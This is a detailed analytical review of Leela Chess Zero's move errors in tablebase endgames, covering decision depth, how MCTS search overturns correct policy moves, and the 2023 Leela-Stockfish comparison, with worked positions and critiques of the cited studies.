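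The three-piece figure has a similar problem, because it rests on five errors, all in KPk. KPk alone has an error rate of 0.058%, higher than the rate for KRkr, which has one more piece. More pieces probably do make endings harder for the network, since they add possible positions and usually lengthen the wins, but the table cannot be used to predict an error rate for six or seven pieces.

In KQRkq, draws were clearly harder than wins. The raw policy erred in 5.19% of the drawn positions and 1.14% of the won ones. At 1,600 simulations, the rates were 0.105% and 0.011%. Drawn positions were 18% of the sample but accounted for half of the raw policy's errors and about two thirds of the errors that remained after the longest search.

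### Errors at each decision depth

To find out which positions are difficult, Haque sorted them by decision depth. In a won position, this is the DTM. In a drawn position, it is the highest DTM that can follow a losing move.

The thesis illustrates this with a drawn KQkq position. White has a king on h6 and a queen on a7, and Black has a king on a1 and a queen on b5. Black is in check and has five legal moves. The two king moves keep the draw. The other three block the check with the queen, which White can capture, and they lose in 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is 17.

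Haque found that the raw policy's error rate was highest at decision depths with few positions in the tablebase, including shallow depths where the win or the punishment is only a few plies away. The error rate tended to be low at depths with many positions, so errors did not simply become more common as depth increased. The pattern was similar in the other four-piece endings and in the KQRkq sample.

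This pattern disappeared after a search of 400 simulations. In KQkr, the only remaining errors were at greater depths, where the error rate did not rise steadily with depth.

The definition of decision depth helps to explain why search has this effect. When decision depth is low, the search can reach a mate in a won position, and it can refute every losing move in a drawn one because those moves all lose quickly. It therefore depends less on the value head. At greater depths, the decisive positions may lie outside a tree of 400 positions, so the choice of move rests on estimates. The raw policy doesn't look ahead, so there is less reason to expect its errors to follow the distance to mate.

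It is less clear how deep a position must be before search fails. Haque, Husna and colleagues state in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk by Müller, that all errors below decision depth 35 disappear with even a small search. That may be true of KQkr, but the thesis reports that some errors remain at shallow depths in KPkq and KQkq, and its case studies include errors by the 400-simulation search at depths of 23 and 33. It is safer to say that search removes nearly all the shallow errors, and that a great decision depth makes an error possible but not likely.

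Haque also found no relationship between the errors after search and the number of positions at each depth, but there were too few errors to say much about this. At 400 simulations, KQkr had 46 errors left among more than 1.5 million positions, and KRkr had none.

### Rare in the tablebase or rare in training

The natural explanation for the raw policy's errors is that the network does badly on positions it rarely met in training, but the thesis does not test this directly. Haque counted positions in the tablebase and left counting them in Leela's training games to future work. The thesis still comes close to claiming this explanation when its conclusion describes the analysis by depth as evaluating "the effect of training sample size".

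The two counts could be very different, because self-play reaches some positions repeatedly and most never. In KRk, for example, a won game that continues to mate must pass through the small depths, however few positions exist there, so training on such games would include many mates in one and two. But in KQkr, White usually wins the rook first, so positions in which mate is close while Black still has the rook may be rare in both the tablebase and training, which would fit Haque's explanation. Only a count of the training games can show how often each depth occurred.

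Comparing whole endings does not support the explanation if the number of tablebase positions is used as a proxy for the amount of training. KPkp has three times as many positions as KQkr and a higher error rate, while KQk and KRk have very few positions and no errors. The comparison is not decisive because endings differ in much more than size, but it shows that having many positions in a tablebase does not guarantee that the network plays them well.

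Chance could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose the network's true error rate were 0.25% at every depth. A depth with 100,000 positions would show a rate very close to 0.25%. A depth with 20 positions would have about a 95% chance of showing no errors, but a single error would put it at 5%. The highest points on the graph would all belong to rare depths even though rarity had no effect. One could test for this by pooling the rare depths and checking whether their combined error rate is still above average. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports such a test, a correlation coefficient or margins of error.

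Rare depths may also have a higher blunder potential (the share of legal moves that are errors), in which case any player would do worse there, whatever its training. Haque's database lists the winning, drawing and losing moves in every position, so a study could compare depths with similar blunder potential.

Errors are linked to rarity in the tablebases, and lack of training is a plausible but untested explanation. A direct test would count how often each decision depth occurs in the T60 training games, then compare depths that are equally common in the tablebases but not in training. The explanation would be much stronger if the errors followed the training counts. It would also matter what the network learned from those positions, including whether the project had corrected the recorded results with tablebases.

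### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have published the same test for a newer Leela network. Haque and colleagues list two follow-up studies from their group, one on Go and one comparing Leela with Stockfish. In the Stockfish comparison, Sadmine and colleagues used a later version of Lc0 but set its rating to 2850 to match Stockfish's. In the endings that Haque and colleagues had also tested, its raw policy made more errors than the strong T60 network had.

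Tests of the newer networks have used puzzles and games rather than complete endgames. Leela Chess Zero's *how well do lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares the accuracy of T80 and BT4 on chess puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a test of BT4's policy on mating puzzles, with 20,000 positions for each length from mate in one to mate in four and 5,000 for mate in five. A mate in five has a DTM of 9 plies, well short of the depths at which most of the T60 network's errors after search occurred. Mating puzzles also contain no drawn positions to defend. A forum thread on BT5, *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (2025), mentions a 3,000-game test, which measures playing strength and not errors in any particular ending.

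BT4 may make fewer errors than T60, or at least different ones. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that convolutional networks like T60 are poorly equipped for pieces that act across the whole board, and queens and rooks are the only pieces besides the kings in KQkq and KQkr. If that weakness caused many of T60's errors there, a transformer should avoid them. It might help less in KPkp, where the difficulty is often in counting moves until both pawns promote. The search in Haque's test took weeks, but rerunning only the raw-policy part on BT4 would need one pass through the network per position, or about 20.7 million in all.

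## When search overturns a correct move

Search corrected almost all of the strong network's policy errors in four-piece endings, but in a few positions it replaced the policy head's correct top move with a mistake. Haque followed several positions simulation by simulation to see how the policy head, the value head and the search interact. Part of the explanation is that the value head's estimates count for more as a search gets longer.

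### How the policy head loses influence

The PUCT rule adds a move's average value Q to an exploration term that depends on the policy head's probability P. If a move keeps receiving the same share of the simulations, its exploration term halves each time the number of simulations quadruples, but Q does not shrink in this way.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) puts this in exact terms. It shows that PUCT distributes its simulations so that the moves' shares y come close to maximising

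Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(P, y), with λ = c·√N / (m + N)

Here N is the number of simulations and m is the number of legal moves. KL(P, y) measures how far the shares differ from the policy head's probabilities, and is zero when they are equal. The weight λ falls roughly as 1/√N, so in a long search the shares depend largely on the average values and little on the policy.

Suppose there are two legal moves and c = 2. The policy head gives the correct move a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, but the wrong move's average value stays 0.05 higher. The formula then gives the correct move about 54% of the first 100 simulations, 37% of the first 1,600 and 20% of the first 10,000. After around 250, the wrong move has received more simulations than the correct one.

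In a real search, a move's average value changes because every simulation adds an estimate from a new position further down. One bad estimate immediately after the move therefore matters less as the search continues, unless the positions below it have similar errors. The policy head also has some indirect influence because it helps decide which positions the search examines in each branch.

### Two queen endings

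An accurate value head can correct the policy head quickly. In the queen ending described earlier, where Black's check from g1 wins and the one from a1 draws, the policy head gives the drawing check a slightly higher probability, but the value head scores the winning check 0.34 higher. With c = 2, when each check has received one of the first 20 simulations, the difference in probability adds only 0.04 to the drawing check's total. In Haque's run, the drawing check had the larger exploration term throughout, but the winning check led after a few simulations.

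When the policy head is wrong, the value head usually seems to be right. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles in which the policy missed the solution, and in 97.0% of them the value head rated the position after the solution higher. Puzzles selected this way cannot show how often the policy is correct and the value head is misleading.

Haque found a mild example of the opposite in another queen ending, where more search corrected a mistake. White has a king on c5 and a queen on g1, Black has a king on a7 and a queen on a8, and White is to move. Moving the king to b5 wins, and moving it to d6 draws. The policy head gives the winning move a slightly higher probability (0.0728 to 0.0702), while the value head gives the drawing move a slightly higher value (0.2834 to 0.2707). Lc0 chose the draw with 400 simulations and the win with 800, because better estimates from deeper positions raised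 the winning move's average value.

The numbers are so close that neither head clearly distinguished the two moves. The policy head counts as correct only because it scored the correct move slightly higher, and the same is true of the next position.

### A pawn race

White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White is to move. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, with a decision depth of 33, while moving the king to b3 only draws. Each pawn needs five moves to promote. After the pawn push, both sides promote on their fifth move and White moves next. After the king move, Black promotes first and also moves next once White has promoted.

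The policy head gives the pawn move 0.3563 and the king move 0.348. The value head gives 0.1053 after the pawn move and 0.1457 after the king move. (One diagram in the thesis swaps these two values, but the thesis text and the Haque conference paper both give them in this order.) Lc0 chose the drawing king move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

The winning line runs 1 d4 g5 2 d5 g4 3 d6 g3 4 d7 g2 5 d8=Q g1=Q. White then checks from d3 and then c3, and Black's king goes to c1 and then d1, since any other square allows mate on b2. A third check, from a1, attacks the king along the first rank, with Black's queen behind it on g1. The king has to leave the rank, and White takes the queen.

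The value head gives 0.9934 for the position after this third check and at least 0.9995 after each of Black's three replies. Its estimates early in the winning line are close to 0, the value of a draw. The first position it confidently rates as won is therefore 15 plies from the root, even though the final checks are forced and simple.

At about 1,500 simulations, the pawn move's PUCT total passed the king move's, and the pawn move began to receive more of the search. Its average rose sharply at 2,200, when the search reached the positions rated above 0.99, but Lc0 did not choose it until 2,700. Part of this delay comes from averaging. If a move has 900 simulations with an average of 0.1, another 100 with a result of 1 raise the average only to 0.19. The rest of the delay arises because Lc0 chooses the move with the most simulations, so the pawn move also had to make up the king move's lead.

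*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* identifies this lag as a weakness of AlphaZero's search. It proposes choosing moves from the shares that maximise the formula above, which respond immediately when an average changes. This method outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks. It might have found the pawn move sooner after 2,200 simulations, but it could not have helped before the search reached the winning positions.

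### Errors that last for thousands of simulations

In one KQRkq position, search abandons a move that both heads rate highest. White has a king on d5, a rook on e7 and a queen on g1. Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which gives check. Of White's five legal moves, two win: moving the rook to e5 to block the check, and moving the king to d4. King moves to c4, c6 and d6 draw. The decision depth is 43.

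The search chose the rook move for its first 36 simulations. The drawing king move to d6 had the highest average from the 37th simulation through the 1,600th. The king move to c6, also a draw, had the most visits from 3,753 to 80,187 simulations. Lc0 settled on a winning move, king to d4, only after that.

The value head ranked a winning move first when it evaluated the positions one ply ahead. The misleading averages came from deeper in the tree, so checking the estimates at the root would not have revealed the problem. Comparing the three standard search lengths would not have revealed it either, because the search chose a drawing move at all three. The error lasted until the search was 50 times as long as the longest in Haque's main test and 100 times as long as Leela's training searches.

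The exact switching points belong to one network, running on a single thread without smart pruning. Other settings could move them considerably.

In a rook ending, the policy head is wrong as well, so search fails to correct a mistake instead of introducing one. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, and White is in check. These are the three moves that matter:

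| King move | Theoretical result | Policy | Value after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| To c3 | Draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| To d3 | Win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| To d5 | Win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

The decision depth is 59. The drawing move had the highest average for 6,000 simulations, and Lc0 switched to d3 only at about 12,000. The value head overrates the draw by more than 0.9 and underrates the win after the king moves to d5 by about 0.6. These two errors could not be separated from the wrong move alone.

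Haque and co-authors conclude that deep search eventually overcame such problems in the endgames they analysed. That holds for the individual searches they extended, but they do not report extending the search for every position still misplayed at 1,600 simulations, so it is unknown how many would need 80,000 or more.

### How rare these positions are

An appendix to Haque's thesis lists every tested position in which the policy head was correct but Lc0 chose a wrong move at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. The four-piece endings have 19, or about one in 1.1 million positions. Seventeen are in KPkp, two are in KPkr and none are in the other four endings. Search corrected about 2,500 policy errors for each position on the list.

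Even this small number is too high, because the KPkp list contains duplicates. Seven pairs of entries each show one position and its copy with the colours swapped, although Haque's method was supposed to count such copies once. That leaves ten distinct KPkp positions. In two of the pairs, including the pawn race above, the copy is also mirrored from left to right, so search made the same mistake in both orientations. If the full KPkp set has similar duplicates, they should have little effect on its error rate, since they increase the number of positions as well as the number of errors.

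Search overturned a correct policy move in at least 17 of the 52 KPkp errors that remained at 1,600 simulations. These cases are therefore very rare among all positions, but fairly common among the errors that remain after a long search. The list also leaves out positions like the second queen ending, where search failed at only one length.

In the KQRkq sample, 27 of 830,716 positions meet the same condition, or about one in 31,000. This is about 35 times the four-piece rate and suggests about 2,700 such positions in the complete ending. Black, with a queen against a queen and rook, is to move in 20 of the 27. The appendix does not give their theoretical values, but most are probably draws that Black must defend.

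### Can averaging fail with correct values?

Haque calls the KQRkq case local pathology. In the 1980s, researchers discovered search pathology in artificial games, where searching deeper with minimax (the principle behind alpha-beta search) led to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that MCTS can have the same problem even when every evaluation is exact.

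Their artificial games have no draws. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and every other move loses it with probability γ, which they call the critical rate. Suppose γ = 1, every position has two moves, and the search examines all of them evenly. Right after the correct move, 100% of positions are wins for the player who made it, compared with 0% after the wrong move. One ply later, the figures are 100% and 50%. After five plies they are about 69% and 66%, because both branches now contain a similar mixture of later mistakes.

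The gap between the two moves shrinks at every ply by a factor equal to the number of legal moves. A deeper search that averages all these positions is therefore less able to distinguish the two moves, even though each individual value is correct. Minimax with exact values would not have this problem.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at γ = 1 if the exploration constant is large enough to spread the search evenly. They then ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations, with imperfect evaluations modelled on Stockfish's. At γ = 1, longer searches made worse decisions with every exploration constant and number of legal moves they tried. At γ = 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

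They also used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess, and found values above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled 10 and 36 plies into games. These results make the mechanism relevant to chess but do not show that it affects Leela. Their version of MCTS has no policy head to concentrate the search on a few moves, and they leave real games to future work.

Haque's examples involve large value errors, so averaging need not be the main cause. Repeating the search from the KQRkq position, with the exact tablebase result in place of the value head's estimate at every new position, could separate the two explanations. If the mistake disappeared, the estimates would be responsible. Haque did not run this test.

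### When the two heads disagree in simpler games

AlphaZero's loss function trains the policy and value heads on separate targets but doesn't require them to agree. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon et al., 2023) studies the consequences in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to check every legal position.

With search, the AlphaZero agent played optimally against a perfect opponent. Its value head was still badly wrong in some positions, confidently predicting a loss where the player to move could win. Its squared error was above 3, out of a maximum of 4, in about 4% of positions. In some of these, the policy head still picked the winning move.

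Grupen and colleagues found the largest errors in positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. No one has yet compared errors with training frequency for Leela's endgames, where Haque could count positions only in the tablebase, not in the training data. The result supports the idea that Leela's value head is least reliable in rare endings, but it is weak evidence about chess because the game they studied lasts at most nine plies.

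Search also masks value errors more easily in short games. A tic-tac-toe search soon reaches finished games, whose true results replace the value head's estimates. In the pawn race, neither side can promote for several moves, and mate is even further away. Search also compensates for the policy head. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a fuller account of the tic-tac-toe work, reports that AlphaZero played considerably worse when it used the policy head alone.

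Grupen and colleagues also give a single score for disagreement between the heads, which is harder to interpret. It compares the policy head's probabilities with probabilities proportional to e^v, where v is the value after each move. Even with perfect values, a winning move gets only about 7.4 times the probability of a losing one, so a policy head that correctly puts all its probability on the winning move would still appear to disagree with the value head.

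*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared complete self-play games with exact solvers. In Connect Four, 78.5% of AlphaZero's moves matched the solver's choice, and all 60 games contained at least one mismatch. But the solver prefers the fastest win and the slowest loss, so many of these mismatches may not have changed the result. Haque would not have counted mismatches that left the result unchanged as move errors.

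Their second game, Chomp, allows a closer comparison. Players take turns removing squares from a grid, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Kong and colleagues scored only winning positions and counted a move as a match if it kept the win. AlphaZero found such a move 60.9% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47.4% on a 10×11 board. It had trained on only about 7,000 games for each board, whereas Grupen and colleagues used 500,000 for tic-tac-toe alone, so the low figures may reflect short training more than any limit of the method.

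Neither match rate separates the policy head from the value head. Another count from the same games is relevant to value errors because it measures how often a game's result contradicted the theoretical value. In Connect Four, the player to move won from 117 of 814 theoretically lost positions, or 14.4%. In Chomp, the figure was 3.1% on the smaller board and 4.3% on the larger. The finished networks played these games, so the games are not training data. If similar upsets occurred in the training games, they would have pushed the value head to overrate such positions.

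## Drawn endgames with extra material

The player with more material usually wins an endgame, so training on self-play results pushes a value head toward rating extra pieces highly. Some endings are drawn despite a large material advantage, and these are natural places to look for draws that a network overrates.

### Four advantages that do not win

The examples below have at most six pieces each, and all are theoretical draws.

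When White has a bishop and a rook's pawn (a pawn on the a- or h-file) against a bare king, the result usually depends on whether the bishop can control the promotion square. Suppose White has a king on b6, a bishop on e3 and a pawn on a5, Black has a king on a8, and White is to move. The pawn promotes on a8, a light square, but the bishop can only reach dark squares. White therefore cannot drive the king out of the corner, and taking away its last free squares gives stalemate. If the bishop starts on e2 instead, White wins easily. The bishop checks from f3, the king has to go to b8, and the pawn advances to promote. The material is the same in both positions, so a network can only tell them apart by combining the pawn's file with the colour of the bishop's squares.

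Two knights can mate a bare king only if the defender makes a mistake. Put the White king on h6, the knights on e5 and f6 and the Black king on g8, with Black to move. Black is in check and has two legal moves: going to f8 draws, while going to h8 allows the knight on e5 to mate from f7. White cannot trap the king in the corner before bringing up the mating knight, because Black would have no legal move and the game would end in stalemate. Giving Black a pawn can turn the draw into a loss. As *two knights endgame* (2019) explains, the pawn gives Black spare moves, which rule out stalemate, and White can then force mate in some positions. If White captures the pawn, the win may disappear.

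Opposite-coloured bishops help the defender because neither bishop can attack the squares the other controls. For example, White has a king on e4, a bishop on c4 and pawns on d5 and e6, and Black has a king on e7 and a bishop on g3. White is two pawns ahead, but the pawns need to advance to d6 and e7, dark squares that White's bishop cannot attack. Black keeps the king on e7 and moves the bishop along the h2-b8 diagonal, which guards d6. White's king can attack at most two squares of that diagonal at a time, so Black's bishop always has a safe move.

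A queen normally beats a rook, and with best play needs at most 31 moves to mate or to win the rook. The exceptions are positions where Black, who has the rook, can win or exchange the queen immediately, force stalemate or give perpetual check. In one such position, the White king is on c3, the queen on c8, the Black king on a5 and the rook on b6, with Black to move. The rook checks from c6 and also attacks the queen. If White's king moves, Black takes the queen. If the queen takes the rook, Black is stalemated, because the queen covers a4, a6, b5 and b6 and the White king covers b4.

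### The 2023 comparison of Leela and Stockfish

Sadmine and colleagues' comparison of Lc0 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1 includes only one of these four types, queen against rook. It covers seventeen endings: four with three pieces, seven with four, and six with five. In the five-piece endings, White had two pieces against a single pawn, and the test used a 1% sample of the positions. Both engines first chose their moves without a normal search.

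In the three-piece endings, neither engine made an error in a drawn position. In won positions, Leela made 173 errors with a queen and 23 with a rook, while Stockfish made 19 with a queen and none with a rook. The table gives the share of positions with a move error in the other thirteen endings, calculated from the published counts.

| Ending | Positions | Share drawn | Leela, won | Leela, drawn | Stockfish, won | Stockfish, drawn |
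|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkb | 922,694 | 24% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| KQkq | 2,228,251 | 58% | 1.57% | 0.52% | 1.93% | 0.69% |
| KQkr | 939,984 | 5% | 0.79% | 4.60% | 0.96% | 9.65% |
| KRkr | 2,677,696 | 71% | 0.23% | 0.39% | 1.63% | 0.86% |
| KPkp | 569,812 | 44% | 1.82% | 1.44% | 1.60% | 3.38% |
| KRkp | 1,509,088 | 26% | 1.17% | 3.14% | 3.56% | 4.12% |
| KQkp | 1,100,711 | 14% | 0.82% | 0.94% | 0.46% | 1.47% |
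| KQBkp | 1,303,137 | 19% | 1.14% | 0.62% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| KQNkp | 1,413,749 | 19% | 1.04% | 0.78% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| KQRkp | 962,437 | 3% | 1.14% | 3.44% | 0.26% | 0.54% |
| KRBkp | 1,613,109 | 21% | 1.29% | 1.16% | 0.92% | 1.35% |
| KRNkp | 1,363,589 | 21% | 1.78% | 2.19% | 1.49% | 1.77% |
| KBNkp | 1,619,214 | 25% | 3.36% | 3.55% | 4.34% | 7.50% |

Across all seventeen endings, Leela erred in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish erred in 1.47% and 1.67%. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that draws are easier for Leela and wins are easier for Stockfish.

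For Leela, that conclusion depends on which endings are included. Its error rate is higher for draws in seven of the thirteen endings in the table and higher for wins in six. Its overall error rate is lower for draws because KQkq and KRkr contribute more than half of all the drawn positions, and Leela rarely errs in them. Without the three endings in which both sides have the same pieces, its error rate is higher for draws (1.83%) than for wins (1.36%). Excluding those endings also widens Stockfish's gap, to 2.61% for draws and 1.42% for wins, so the conclusion about Stockfish still holds.

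The result for queen against rook is better supported because Haque found the same with a different network. In both studies, wins were also harder than draws in KQkq. The results differ for KRkr, where Haque's network did better in draws and the 2023 network did better in wins.

### Whose move it was

Sadmine and colleagues do not state which side was to move, but their counts show that the data include positions with White to move and positions with Black to move. They list 2,896 drawn positions with a queen against a bare king and 2,796 with a rook. White always wins both endings when moving first, so Black must be to move in all of these draws. Because they left out positions that are lost for the player to move, "won" means won for that player.

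In KQkb, Black cannot win with a lone bishop, so White is to move in all 701,738 won positions, and Leela's 2,638 errors there are failures to win with the queen. White cannot lose, so the 538 errors in drawn positions are all Black's. The error rates in won and drawn positions therefore measure different tasks, attacking with a queen and defending with a bishop. This division is less strict in KQkr because Black wins if White loses the queen for nothing.

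That difference probably explains why draws look easy in one ending and hard in the other. In KQkb, Black draws by taking an undefended queen, and most of the drawn positions are probably of this kind, where the saving move is obvious. In KQkr, taking an undefended queen leaves Black with a rook against a bare king, which normally wins, so these easy decisions count as won positions. The remaining draws are harder to play and involve exchanges of the rook for a defended queen, pins, and stalemate tricks like the one above.

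The endings with an extra piece against a pawn fit this explanation fairly well. In KQBkp, if Black captures the queen, White has a bishop against a pawn, which is often a draw. In KQRkp, White keeps a rook if Black takes the queen and a queen if Black takes the rook, so a capture is less likely to lead to a draw. Draws make up only 3% of the KQRkp sample, and Leela's error rate in them is more than five times as high as in KQBkp. But KBNkp does not fit. A capture there leaves only a bishop or knight against the pawn, yet Leela's error rate in drawn positions is 3.55%.

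Whatever the cause, these rates describe defence, not whether the value head overrates White's chances.

### How comparable the two engines were

Stockfish's network scores positions and has no policy head to assign probabilities to moves, although Sadmine and colleagues label its column "policy". To choose a move, a program has to compare the network's scores for the positions after each legal move, and the paper does not describe how this step worked. Leela's value head, used in the same way, would have been a closer match for Stockfish's network.

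The rating setting may also have caused some of Stockfish's errors. Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to 2850, the highest rating that Stockfish 15.1 offered, to make them similar in strength. In Stockfish, the rating takes effect only if a separate option to limit strength is on. The engine then compares several candidate moves and, by design, sometimes plays one with a lower score. Even the top rating leaves it below full strength. The paper does not report whether the option was on, though the wish to match the engines suggests that it was. An unknown share of Stockfish's errors may therefore come from this limit, and only a rerun without it could show how many.

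It is also unclear how Leela came to be rated 2850. One way would be to choose a network with a self-play rating near that number, but such ratings are not comparable with Stockfish's, and the paper does not name the network it used. Surprisingly, that network made 173 errors with a queen against a bare king, more than the 109 made by Haque's barely trained T60 network, while Haque's strong network made none. Yet in KQkq it erred only about one-ninth as often as the barely trained network. The published settings do not explain why it did worse than that network in one endgame and much better in the other.

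The sets of positions also differ in size. Sadmine and colleagues have 569,812 KPkp positions, while Haque's test has 4,733,080. Duplicates in Haque's set may account for part of the gap. Sadmine and colleagues may also have removed too many positions as equivalent, because their list of symmetries includes mirroring along the diagonal. That symmetry is valid only without pawns, since a pawn can move in just one direction. If they applied it to every ending, they would have kept 462 arrangements of the two kings instead of 1,806 and lost about three quarters of the pawn positions. This would not explain the gap in KQkr, which has no pawns. Sadmine and colleagues have 939,984 positions for that ending and Haque has 1,579,833, even though Haque's filter was stricter.

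These problems matter more for the ranking of the engines than for the pattern within Leela's results. Leela had the lower error rate in 11 of the 14 comparisons on four-piece endings, but Stockfish had the lower rate in 9 of the 12 on five-piece endings. The reversal could be due to the added piece, the particular endings, or the way Stockfish's move was chosen.

### Search, centipawns and attacked pawns

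Sadmine and colleagues repeated four of the comparisons with searches of up to 400 positions: drawn KQkr, won KRkr, and both won and drawn KRkp. Both engines made far fewer errors, the gap between them narrowed, and Leela stayed ahead in all four. The researchers chose these cases because the gap without search was large, and Leela had been ahead in each. The test therefore does not show whether Stockfish stays ahead with search in the endings where it led without it.

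They also measured how much worse the engines scored the wrong moves than the correct ones, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). In four-piece positions that only Leela misplayed, the average was −408, with a standard deviation of 1,739. In those that only Stockfish misplayed, it was +282, with a standard deviation of 1,476. They take the larger distance from zero to mean that Leela evaluates its mistaken positions more accurately. The figures support this only weakly, because the spread is several times the average, the paper does not explain why the signs differ, and a centipawn score is an engine's estimate. The calculation also does not compare Leela's value head with the theoretical value.

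The last experiment used won positions in which Black's only pawn was either under attack or safe. Leela did better with the pawn under attack in all eight endings tested. In KQBkp, the pawn was under attack in 41% of Leela's errors and 53% of the positions it played correctly, which works out to error rates of about 0.9% with the pawn under attack and 1.4% with it safe. Sadmine and colleagues considered the 41% surprisingly high because White could simply take the pawn, but it is lower than the share among correctly played positions.

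Stockfish shows the opposite pattern in KQRkp, where 87% of its errors came in positions where the pawn was under attack. Its error rate was about 0.39% in those positions and 0.08% in the rest. Both rates are low, but ordinary endgame difficulty does not easily explain a fivefold increase when White has a capture available. If the strength limit was on, deliberate errors are one possible explanation.

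### Draws that Leela rated as winning

The clearest published example of a network overrating a drawn position is the rook ending described earlier, with the White king on c4 and pawn on c7 against the Black king on a5 and rook on b4. After White's king moves to c3, which only draws, Haque reports a value of 0.9144 from the strong T60 network. Since the probabilities of a win, draw and loss add up to one, the network cannot have given the draw more than 8.6%.

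White has only a pawn, one step from promotion, against Black's rook. Black can reply by moving the rook to b6. If White then promotes to a queen, the position is the queen-against-rook draw shown at the start of this section. Black checks from c6, and White must allow stalemate or lose the queen. Promoting to a rook avoids the stalemate, but rook against rook is also a draw here. If White's king had gone to d3 instead of c3, Black would not have the check from c6, and White would win.

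The value head may well have made this mistake because White is about to reach an ending that is nearly always won, and the exception depends on where White's king stands. Haque did not test this explanation. The stalemate trick may also explain why search took so long to correct the error. The trick begins with a rook check on an undefended square where the queen can capture the rook. A policy head might well give such a move a tiny probability, and the search would then hardly examine it. Haque does not report the probability of the check, so this second explanation is a guess.

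The value 0.9144 may still be a reasonable forecast of self-play. If self-play defenders often overlook the same check, White will win many of these games.

Haque's other examples are less extreme. In the two queen endings and the pawn race described earlier, all with level material, the same network valued the drawing moves at less than 0.3, hardly a clear advantage. Haque selected these positions to explain wrong or contested move choices, so they cannot show how often the network overrates a draw.

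None of the examples involves a wrong-coloured bishop, two knights or opposite-coloured bishops. A simple test would run the value head on every drawn position in KBPk and KNNk with the stronger side to move, and record how often its estimate exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. Both endings have only four pieces, so the test would need little compute. The six-piece tables would allow the same comparison on a sample of endings with opposite-coloured bishops. *Diversifying AI* (2023) includes blocked positions in which White is far ahead in material and still cannot win, but most have far too many pieces for a tablebase, so they belong under fortresses.

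### Forum cases and neighbouring evidence

Users often report that Leela mishandles drawn endings, but they rarely include Leela's evaluation. MikeGL and muxecoid (2018), in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, discuss a computer tournament game in which Leela, playing Black, reached a rook and pawn against a bishop. White had a king on a2 and a bishop on d5, and Black had a king on b4, a rook on e7 and a pawn on a3. Muxecoid complained that any proper modern engine would have won the endgame, but MikeGL looked up this position in a tablebase and found that it was a draw.

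The position is again drawn because of a rook's pawn. Black's pawn promotes on a1, a dark square, and White has a light-squared bishop. White's king can stay in the corner, while the bishop helps stop Black's king and rook from driving it out. The thread mentions a score of about +1 for Leela's side, but MikeGL took it from Stockfish, so it is not evidence of a value error by Leela. The complaint, as muxecoid later explained, concerned an earlier position with more pieces on the board.

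People and engines can easily mistake a draw for a win, or a win for a draw, in endings of this kind. In *Rook versus Bishop*, Müller and Haworth used tablebases to check five endings based on a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn. They found that the path to the draw was narrower than earlier analysis had suggested, and they report that engines without tablebases still missed some of the wins.

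In another thread, *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020), Leela users argue about whether its endgame play is poor or merely ugly. One user, glbchess64, says its real trouble is in endings with queens on the board. The 2023 error rates give little support to this as a general rule. In drawn positions, Leela's error rate was high in KQkr but low in KQkb and KQkq, and it was above 3% in KRkp and KBNkp, which begin without queens. The comparison is indirect because the thread is about other networks and normal play with search.

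The same thread describes a game in which Leela gave up its queen in a position that was apparently drawn both before and after the move. Warren D. Smith points out that this was technically not a mistake but eliminated any chance that a fallible opponent would lose. If both positions really were draws, an engine that valued both at 0 would have had no reason to keep the queen. An accurate value head can therefore produce play that looks like endgame ignorance, and a spectator cannot tell the difference without seeing the engine's evaluations.

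Papers that do report Leela's evaluations mostly deal with errors other than overrated draws, such as underrated wins. *Impartial Games* (2022) describes positions where the result depends on who runs out of useful moves, a common theme in endgames. In one, White can force mate in two moves, starting with a queen sacrifice, but Leela's network does not immediately identify the mate without search. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela overlooked a forced mate in five.

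*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a way to find value errors without knowing the theoretical value. It generated 200,000 random pawnless positions with equal material, applied seven board symmetries to each, and recorded the largest difference between Leela's evaluations after searches of 400 positions. Without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change the theoretical value, so if two versions of a position receive 0.6 and 0.1, at least one evaluation is off by 0.25 or more. The test could not identify which evaluation was closer to the truth because the positions had too many pieces for the complete tablebases, but a tablebase could do so for endgames such as KQkr or KNNk.

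## Long forced wins and the fifty-move rule

An engine can evaluate a won position correctly and still fail to win it. Some tablebase wins take hundreds of moves, and the fifty-move rule turns many of them into draws. Even when the win is short, an engine can keep choosing moves that preserve the win without getting any closer to mate.

### The longest known wins

The table gives the longest known wins, in moves by the winning side. The number of pieces includes the kings.

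| Pieces | Moves | Ending | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | Pawn against bare king | Mate |
| 4 | 43 | Pawn against rook | Mate |
| 5 | At least 115 | Two knights against pawn | Mate |
| 6 | 262 | Rook and knight against two knights | Mate |
| 7 | 549 | Queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight | Mate |
| 8 | 584 | A pawnless ending | Conversion |

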